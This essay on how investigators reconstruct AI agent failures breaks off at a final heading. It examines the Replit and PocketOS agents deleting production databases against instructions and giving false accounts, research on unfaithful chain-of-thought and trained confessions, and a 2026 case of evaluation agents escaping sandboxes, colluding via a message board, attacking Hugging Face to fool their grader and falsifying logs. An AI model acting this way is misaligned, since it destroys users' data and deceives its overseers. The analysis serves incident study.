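Lemkin had spent more than a week building an app. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the database anyway. SaaStr later put the loss at 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company records.

The agent's admission was correct. Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that NDTV reproduces that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the one the live app used. Masad's statement is better evidence of the deletion than the agent's because Replit could check its own systems.

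The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, did not work for databases. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025), Lemkin announced on 19 July that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's public guide already stated that a rollback reversed database changes. The guide described this as a feature of the development environment, where people test software, but Lemkin's test and live versions shared one database.

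SaaStr calls the agent's false claim about rollback deception, but separately lists the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups as a problem. An agent without that information could easily write something false about rollback without trying to hide anything. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. To decide between these, an investigator would check whether the agent had come across the correct information earlier in the session. Ignorance seems more likely, since the agent made the claim while openly admitting to the deletion. But Lemkin had also caught it inventing data and test results, so his suspicion was reasonable.

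The agent said it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. The transcript would show whether the queries returned nothing, but logs don't record panic. Hackaday (2025) reports that the agent ran a database "push", a command that changes a database's structure to match the code. An agent might run this to repair a database that looked empty, and in that case "panicked" adds nothing to the explanation. The agent also didn't explain why the queries came back empty. If this really happened before the push, an investigator needs to know whether the queries were faulty or some of the data was already gone.

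Lemkin supplied part of the agent's confession in his questions. Tom's Hardware quotes him asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question includes the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze, so the agent only had to agree. Lemkin also asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had the agent write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team, and argues that forcing a model to admit mistakes is a bad idea. It is certainly a bad way to gather evidence, because the wording of a question can influence the answer. Loftus and Palmer changed witnesses' answers by changing one verb, and Lemkin's question described nearly the whole incident.

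Hackaday repeated the agent's false claim about rollback on 23 July, four days after Lemkin had corrected it, reporting as fact that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. A later reader could mistake that article for independent confirmation of what the agent had said.

Human accounts of the incident also leave it unclear what Lemkin told the agent not to do. The Register quotes him saying that he told it eleven times in capital letters "not to do this", after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people. SaaStr's account links the eleven warnings to the code freeze. The chat history would show which is right. Masad promised a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened, so Replit evidently did not think the agent's confession was enough.

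### The PocketOS confession, 2026

Two of the companies involved in a similar case, which the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to 24 April 2026, have given detailed accounts of it. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging (test) environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent met a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The volume held the production database, and the agent deleted it using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

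Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published its reply as a confession. He wrote that he was not speculating about what had gone wrong, because the agent had put it on record. But PocketOS could check only some of the claims in the reply, and mostly could not check the others.

| What the agent wrote | What could check it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The user's messages in the transcript |
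| It did not check whether the two environments shared the volume | The agent's tool calls before the deletion |
| It did not read Railway's documentation first | The same tool calls |
| Its instructions prohibited destructive git commands | The saved instructions |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning text from before the deletion, if anyone kept it |
| It meant to fix the credentials problem | The same reasoning text, with some support from the order of the tool calls |

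The first four rows describe actions and circumstances, which the agent could have got right by rereading the session. The last two give reasons. The guess about staging is plausible and might be true, but an agent that never considered the scope of the deletion could write the same sentence once it knew that production was gone. The wording may also have come from the agent's instructions, since the reply opens by quoting a rule against guessing, apparently one of PocketOS's own, and then explains the deletion as a guess.

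Crane reads the reply as an admission that the agent had broken every safety rule it was given, which is more than the quoted text supports. The only Cursor rule the agent quotes in full concerns git, a program for managing versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent treated the deletion as a worse case of what the rule prohibits, which is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose but still an interpretation.

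Railway's account is useful evidence of what the agent did. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway received an authenticated request to delete the volume and carried it out at once. He adds that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway's servers would have recorded the request but not the agent's reasoning. Abdelwahab's explanation of the motive probably comes from Crane's post, and so from the agent, which means it isn't a second source.

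Crane was also wrong about the backups. Unlike the false belief at Replit, which came from the agent, his came from Railway's documentation and website. Railway had written in its documentation that wiping a volume deleted its backups, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had made them look unavailable on the website. Crane believed that the newest backup he could recover was three months old, and PocketOS restored its service from that. Railway later recovered all the data.

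### Where the explanation comes from

A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, from the text it has received. For the Replit agent, this text probably included its instructions, some or all of the session so far, and Lemkin's question. The model has no stored record of its reasons to consult, so it writes an explanation that fits the session and the question. That explanation may or may not describe what happened inside the model when it issued the command.

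A model may still have access to some of its earlier computation. When it processes a session, it calculates intermediate values for each token and can use them when it writes later tokens. If the session is intact, these include the values for the delete command. The model could therefore report something true about its earlier state, but it isn't guaranteed to. Many products also shorten long sessions or remove old reasoning text, as Claude Code did by mistake in March 2026.

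One way to test a model's explanation is to give the same transcript to a different model that had no part in the failure. If the second model also writes that the agent guessed, the first model's explanation may contain only what a careful reader could have worked out. In a related study, *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same facts about that behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the others could, which suggests some private access. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones, and deleting a production database in the middle of a long session is closer to the complex tasks.

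### Whether reasoning text mentions what changed an answer

The chain of thought has one clear advantage over a confession, because the model writes it before it acts and before anyone is angry. Researchers can test whether it discloses what influenced an answer by adding a hint to the question. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, but answers D when the researchers ask again and add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. The hint probably changed the answer, so the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it.

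Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this test with six kinds of hint. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. They also studied models that learned to exploit a hint because training rewarded it. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), these models mentioned what they were doing less than 2% of the time.

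Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models. He used 498 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 41,832 runs, and the hints always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 runs with a hint in the text, the model switched to the hinted answer. He then used two methods to measure whether the models acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for words such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgment, and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

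| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data attached to the question contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
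| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude's overall figure was 69.7%, much higher than Chen and colleagues had found. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. So an investigator can't assume that a faithfulness rate from one study applies to the agent that failed.

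For the professor's hint, the rate of acknowledgment depended heavily on how acknowledgment was defined. The word search and panel counted one in almost every case, while Claude classified the reasoning as relying on the professor in only about half. A text might mention the professor's opinion but reach D by working through the chemistry instead. An investigator who finds the suspected influence mentioned in a transcript may therefore still not know whether it affected the answer.

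Some of Young's lower figures may be too low. The panel was given only 4,000 characters (roughly 1,000 tokens) of each reasoning text, but one model typically wrote 3,818 tokens. If Claude was given the same shortened texts, it would have missed any later acknowledgment. When a model is unsure, its answer may also change by chance to the hinted one. Young's sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed 186 answers. If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row were also accidental, and none of those texts mentioned the hint, the true acknowledgment rate would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. This is a rough upper estimate because the sixth hint may have influenced some answers.

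He also compared the reasoning text with the final answer, this time using only a word search. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. That seems too strong, since the prompt asked them to select one option, and a reply of "D" leaves little room to mention the hint. An investigator who has only the final answers will miss most of these mentions, so it matters whether the company kept the reasoning text.

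Young also cites a more encouraging result, from a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If that held for other models and for agents at work, reasoning text would be most informative when something had pushed the model towards a bad outcome. But the result comes from one model solving puzzles, and the models in Young's own study failed to mention many hints that led them to wrong answers.

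### Omission and invention in reasoning text

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread across a very large number of values, so a short text can't describe all of it. The paper holds that a text that doesn't mention the professor may still describe real steps in the reasoning. This distinction resembles the one between errors and omissions in human testimony.

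They first ran the hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the texts failed. They then applied other tests to the failures. In one, they replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had been contributing to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of these texts in many settings, and for 60% in one setting. In another test, they altered the model so that it partly unlearned a single step of the reasoning. For one of the models, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

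Zaman and Srivastava also asked for many reasoning texts per question instead of one. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned him came close to 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b. They take this as a sign that the single texts had been incomplete. But even a small chance per text can produce a figure that high. If each text had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, and the chance was the same for every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. For the other two models, the chance of at least one mention stayed below 50%. For hints in hidden data or marked with black squares, extra texts made almost no difference.

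An investigator usually has only one text from the failed run, and it can omit the cause even if another run would have mentioned it. But if the company still has the session, it can use the method for replay, generating the reasoning before the deletion a few hundred times and reading what appears. A motive that appears in 40 of 200 texts deserves a closer look even if the original left it out. The black squares suggest that some influences might not appear in any of the texts.

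Their last experiment used causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has on the answer through the reasoning text from the effect it has by other routes. They found that a hint could change the reasoning, and the reasoning could then change the answer, even though the text never mentioned the hint. In such a case the written argument does lead to the answer, but an investigator who reads it won't learn that the hint influenced it. The researchers do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful, and their results don't rule out texts that give a false reason.

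### Sums and planted thoughts

In the hint experiments, researchers inferred a model's reasons from its answers. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also compared a model's explanation with its internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the total, another calculated that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one, and then add the tens.

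Claude's explanation gives a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, but it is a false account of how the model found it. The model probably learned to explain arithmetic from people's descriptions, separately from learning to add. There is some room for doubt, because "How did you get that?" can be a request for the working, and a person who adds by feel might answer the same way. The tracing method also works on an approximate copy of the model, and the researchers say it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, arithmetic is a favourable case for self-report, because there is nothing to hide and the question is clear.

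In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey reported evidence to the contrary. He recorded the pattern of internal values that a concept such as shouting or bread produces in a model, then added that pattern while the model was doing something else. He told the model that researchers might have planted a thought and asked whether it noticed one. When he planted a concept at the most effective depth and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. It almost never claimed to detect one when he had planted nothing. It sometimes reported the planted thought before writing anything related to it, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own words.

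In a second experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word a mistake. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's internal values from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and sometimes gave a reason for it. The visible text was the same in both versions, so the model must have used something from its earlier internal state to decide whether the word was intentional, though the reason it gave was made up.

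A model can therefore have real but unreliable access to what it was computing. A 20% detection rate under the best conditions is scientifically interesting but of little use to PocketOS. The experiments also planted single, strong concepts, and nobody knows how well the ability extends to explaining something like why the agent deleted a volume.

### Training a model to confess

People give weight to a confession because whoever confesses usually loses something by it, as Cruise did when it paid a criminal fine, but an AI agent loses nothing by confessing. Companies also train models to be agreeable, so a model may accept all the blame because an angry user says it is at fault.

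In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make confessions more reliable by training a version of GPT-5 to add a separate report after its main answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes where it was unsure. A second model grades the report for honesty alone. The grade does not affect the reward for the main answer, so hiding a shortcut earns the model no extra reward.

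Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all runs, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If a model broke instructions in 20% of runs (an invented figure), 4.4% would mean it failed to confess more than a fifth of its violations. The researchers describe the improvement from training as modest, and say many of the remaining failures occurred because the model did not realise it had broken an instruction.

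Trained confessions are mostly reports of actions. The grader can compare "I edited the test instead of fixing the code" with the transcript and reward the model when the two agree. It can't check "I did this because I was short of time" in the same way, so training could just as easily reward a convincing story as a true explanation. A confession of actions would help an investigator find the right place in a long transcript, but the investigator would still need to read the transcript.

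### How well people explain their own choices

A human engineer's explanation of why they ran a command may also be unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) questioned people's ability to report the reasons for their own actions. In one study, the researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the pair on the far left got 12%. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

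Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their choices and, when asked for a reason, give one that seems a likely cause of that kind of behaviour. In support, they found that observers given only a description of the situation often gave the same explanations as the participants. The equivalent test for an AI system is to give the transcript to a second model and compare its explanation with the first model's.

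Smith and Miller (1978) replied that the test was unfair. The researchers could see the effect of position because they compared many people's choices, but each shopper made only one. A shopper who examined the stockings from left to right, found no difference and settled on the last pair might have described those steps correctly if asked. The same objection applies to the hint experiments. Researchers know that mentioning the professor changed the answer because they ran the question twice, but the model received only one version and had no information about what it would have answered otherwise. It could still have reported that it gave weight to the professor.

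Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they solve a problem, but are much less reliable when someone later asks them why they did something. On this view, thinking aloud, which the chain of thought resembles, is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, like the Replit agent's confession.

In a choice-blindness experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these rounds. In many of the others, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features, such as earrings, that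 appeared only in the rejected photograph.

Those explanations must have been invented, since the earrings could not have influenced a choice of the other woman. But the choice had little consequence, and people may not have had much reason to report. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with trained interviewers, who helped some participants go back over how they had chosen, step by step. Those participants noticed the switch 80% of the time. So people can have access to a decision they would otherwise misreport, if someone asks how they made it before asking them to justify it. The interviewers at Emory could not recover the Challenger students' memories in a similar way, but those memories were nearly three years old.

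### Where the likeness to confabulation holds

The Replit agent's explanation that it "panicked" resembles the reasons people gave for choosing the stockings. Panic is a familiar explanation when an engineer destroys a database, and the model's training data probably included many accounts by engineers who had done so. Lemkin, like the experimenter with the photographs, presented an outcome and asked for an explanation. In both cases the explanation can be fluent, fit the visible facts and be false without any intention to deceive, and to that extent it fits the meaning of confabulation.

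The comparison is limited because the engineer and the agent have different records of what happened. The engineer has hazy but continuous memories of the afternoon, while the agent may have a verbatim record of every command or no record at all. An agent with the full transcript should therefore report what it did much more accurately than a person could, and an investigator has less excuse for accepting an error. An agent without the transcript may answer just as fluently, whereas a human witness who has forgotten something will sometimes say so.

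Confabulating patients and participants in choice-blindness experiments also seem to believe what they say. It is disputed whether a language model believes anything in that sense. An investigator needs to know whether the model would have given a different account if the cause had been different, and that doesn't require settling the dispute.

An investigator can sometimes test whether the wording of a question shaped a model's account. This was harder with Petitmengin's participants, because the first interview about a choice became part of their memory of it. If Replit still had the session and the same version of the model, it could restore the session to the point just before Lemkin's first question and ask a hundred copies, "What happened to the database?" It could then ask another hundred the question Lemkin used. If "panicked" appeared mainly in the second set of answers, the word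 would be evidence of the question's influence and very weak evidence about the deletion.

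## The Hugging Face intrusion, 2026: establishing what happened

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike Lemkin and Crane, who knew which agent had deleted their data and could ask it why, Hugging Face's staff did not know whose agents these were. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which did not realise this until nine days after they first got in.

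OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. But the agents shared a server called Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages, and some discovered that they could use it to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used it this way, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Agents also found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how to fool the program that scored their tasks. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code.

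### Three reconstructions

The first account appeared on 16 July, in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so staff used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. They say this let them reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials in hours instead of days.

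Hugging Face correctly inferred that the attack was carried out by autonomous agents working from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and using software that seemed built for security research. It could not tell which model the agents ran on, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. In fact, about 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing internally, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity filters switched off.

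OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that draws on its internal records and gives times to the minute for events from 20 April to 20 July. OpenAI could trace the agents from their assigned tasks to Hugging Face's servers, but it was also investigating its own failure. It hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

METR published its report the same day. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

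| Investigator | Main records | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A log of more than 17,000 events from the attack | The agents' instructions, their reasoning and the model they ran on |
| OpenAI | Its own internal records, plus what Hugging Face told it | Hugging Face's systems, except through what the agents retrieved and what Hugging Face shared |
| METR | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning text, and over 70,000 messages and files from the board | Anything that OpenAI did not supply |

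These accounts are only partly independent. OpenAI's report drew on METR's investigation, and METR took some details of what happened inside Hugging Face from the two companies' timelines. But METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its job did not include checking the report's claims.

Both reports give times for some of the same main steps, so the two can be compared. OpenAI's times are exact, while METR had to estimate most of its own. All times are in UTC.

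| Event | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| The main message board begins | 8 July, 16:01 | 8 July, about 23:00 |
| An agent finds Hugging Face credentials and shares them | 10 July, 09:41 | 10 July, about 09:40 |
| An agent first extracts internal data from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, about 04:40 |
| An agent first runs commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 July, about 16:00 |

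The seven-hour difference in the first row is probably because OpenAI dated the board from the first test entry and METR dated it from the first message. METR writes that the agent that started the board made test entries for about seven hours before it posted a message for other agents.

The reports differ on how many credentials the agent found on 10 July. METR mentions two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14. The agent's reasoning text refers to "multiple accounts", which fits either number.

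### How the companies found they were investigating one event

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its research systems. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and began shutting down the ExploitGym runs, but they still had no reason to connect them to Hugging Face.

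They then discovered that the agents had been storing material in someone's account at an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files there and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion into its systems, and that its investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

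The hostname is probably the strongest of these matches. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to leave behind the name of a server inside OpenAI's research environment. The account is weaker evidence, because its login details had leaked online and anyone could have used them. OpenAI does not say which two credentials matched, so it is unclear how much they add. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where another attacker could also have found them, and had taken others from inside the company's systems.

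Still, the matches support one another because the two companies compiled their evidence separately. Hugging Face had replaced the two credentials before OpenAI told it about them, so it can't have added them to its records in response to the warning. In the invented example, the supplier's report copied the administrator's ticket, so agreement between the two added no evidence.

Hugging Face's log may already have contained a clue, the hostname, when the company wrote on 16 July that it did not know which model was responsible. But only OpenAI's records could show which agents had been using that server and what they had been told to do.

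### How METR rebuilt the times

The transcripts OpenAI supplied gave an approximate start and end time for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

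Suppose an agent saw the time 10:00 at entry 100 of its transcript and 10:30 at entry 160. METR's method would date entry 120 to 10:10, because it is a third of the way between those two entries. The method assumes that every entry takes equally long. If entry 110 was a command that ran for 20 minutes, the true time of entry 120 would be about 10:23.

METR tested the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from the times around it and comparing the two. It did this about 139,000 times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours.

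This test overstates the method's accuracy. Known times tend to occur close together, so most of the hidden ones had another known time nearby. Actions in long stretches without known times are harder to date, and the test rarely covered them.

METR therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. In ten of them, METR thought the agent had seen the time, and METR's times were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell in between, and METR's estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. This is a better test because the correct times came from OpenAI's records, but ten estimates are too few to rule out occasional large errors. If one estimate in ten were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would contain no bad ones about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). METR accepts that some of its times may be wrong by hours.

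The agents found credentials on 10 July and got into Hugging Face's servers the next day, and timing errors of a few minutes don't change that broad sequence. Such errors matter more for establishing who did something first. In one transcript, METR's software dated an event to before the board existed, and METR concluded that the time, the order of the entries or its reading of the event was wrong.

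### How METR tested whether it had the right transcripts

If METR had a complete set of transcripts, it should be able to trace any message on the board to the agent that wrote it.

METR first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. During its second visit, in early August, METR took a random sample of messages and looked for their authors. It identified 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but found authors for only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found authors for six. OpenAI then ran a larger check, which suggested that METR had about 30% of the relevant activity.

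OpenAI invited METR back and gave it 1,196 transcripts, some of which it already had. This time OpenAI had used a simpler rule, which was to include every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location on Artifactory. METR sampled 100 messages again. It found the exact action that had written 93 of them and the probable author of six more. It could not trace the remaining one. (METR's breakdown of the six adds up to seven, perhaps because one message fits two of its categories.)

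METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. This claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support. If agents missing from the set had written 5% of the messages, there would still be about a 4% chance of finding no more than one untraceable message in 100. METR also estimates that it has only a bit over 90% of the activity, because some transcripts from the agents in its set have parts missing.

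The larger set changed METR's findings. METR learned only on the third visit that some transcripts contained falsified entries. It also learned that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a phase of one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. Without the test on 15 messages, METR might have published a confident report based on less than a third of the evidence.

However, the test would miss any agent that took part in the attack without using the board. METR drew the sample from the board, and OpenAI chose the transcripts because they mentioned the board, so such an agent would appear in neither and would not change the match rate. METR also searched for communication elsewhere and found only a small amount, but it searched the same transcripts.

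The headline figures also depend on definitions. METR counted about 700 attackers by having GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and flag agents that had attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped others to do so, for example by looking for leaked credentials. An agent that only searched the web could therefore be counted. The figure of over 70,000 messages and files comes from the board itself. When METR built a second database from the transcripts, it got about 110,000 messages, probably because this included messages that agents tried and failed to post.

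### What is missing

Some of the missing records predate the attack. Agents had used an earlier message board on Artifactory, and OpenAI told METR that the board's messages were lost when it replaced the server on 6 July. METR saw only one transcript from before that date. But OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage, and it quoted a message that an agent left there in May. At least some of the messages therefore survived, although agents could no longer reach them after the replacement. METR may lack earlier evidence more because OpenAI did not provide it than because it was lost.

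Other records disappeared during the attack. The agents' containers (the isolated environments they worked in) sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the latest part of an agent's transcript and its memory of that period, but left its messages on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had found messages it didn't remember sending. METR estimates that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they joined the board is missing from the transcripts because of resets.

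Some transcripts also stop too early. METR's sample included messages that agents posted between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after their transcripts ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects something outside the agents shut them down, but it does not know what. OpenAI's report doesn't mention the shutdown, although the company should be able to explain it from its records.

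Agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory, files on an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through Artifactory. METR thinks the estimate is about right but did not check it carefully.

Agents may also have altered the board. METR found attempts to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded. However, OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR had no transcripts from that day. METR considers tampering unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it.

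OpenAI further limited the evidence by defining the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. In practice, METR looked at little from before 7 July. Redwood's summary of the same title, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), gives the official period as 7 to 13 July.

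OpenAI also redacted METR's report. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning text, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim, so METR had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the research model and some figures on the size of the experiment. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Readers still cannot check, for example, why METR first estimated that resets had erased 7.5% of activity but now prefers 3% to 4%, because its reasons are redacted.

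### Whether the transcripts are accurate

METR found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. This sounds incompatible with OpenAI's report, which says that agents tried to manipulate their records but that none of the attempts OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors used different logs from the ones METR read. OpenAI doesn't say that they did, and METR guesses that a grader checking for cheating would have used the same kind of transcript that METR had. METR also reports that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no grader that read transcripts. If so, the falsified entries could not have changed a score, but that doesn't rule out an effect on the monitors.

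OpenAI probably meant instead that no agent changed an entry after the system had saved it, though this is a narrow reading of "affected". METR found many attempts to rewrite earlier entries but no successes, which fits this reading. An entry can still be false when the system saves it, as when the invented file tool wrote "deleted" before the drive rejected the command. Taken at face value, OpenAI's statement conflicts with METR's finding unless they referred to different logs. OpenAI could settle this by saying which logs it meant.

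Falsification probably had little effect on METR's timeline. The falsified entries that METR found were brief tests and obvious to a reader. But an earlier automated search for deception had missed them, and METR thinks the true share is somewhat above 7%. METR also could not rule out more skilful falsification that left no trace. The messages on the board give some protection against this, because other agents' transcripts often record the same events.

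### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

OpenAI had several warnings. Its report gives this sequence:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
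| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws they had found |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and the new message board began that afternoon.

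Responders identified a message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it, and of how significant the agents' communication was, when they dealt with the crash on 5 July. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, but METR does not say whether the researchers knew this in May or learned it during the investigation.

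The report only partly explains why. It says that the behaviour of AI agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take people from several specialist teams. The repairs of 5 and 6 July are consistent with this. Staff removed a shared password, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and reported the flaw to the company that makes Artifactory. These were sensible responses to a server flaw, but they would not stop agents that had learned to look for one another from trying another route, as they then did.

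Hindsight makes all three warnings look clearer than they would have been at the time. ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so a security alert about them on 27 June may have looked like a normal part of the test. An investigator would want to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff handled that month, but OpenAI doesn't say. The decision to restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a server outside their assigned task. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

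OpenAI has not published its tickets or messages, whereas investigators in the Cruise case published who wrote which message and when. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the responders on 27 June mentioned the message board in their notes, or whether anyone read those notes on 5 July. METR could not answer these questions because the effectiveness of OpenAI's response was outside its scope.

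OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning text would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about the board. But OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so success on this incident is weaker evidence that the system would catch unfamiliar behaviour. And an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI had alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests either continued or resumed within days.

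### The dispute over independence

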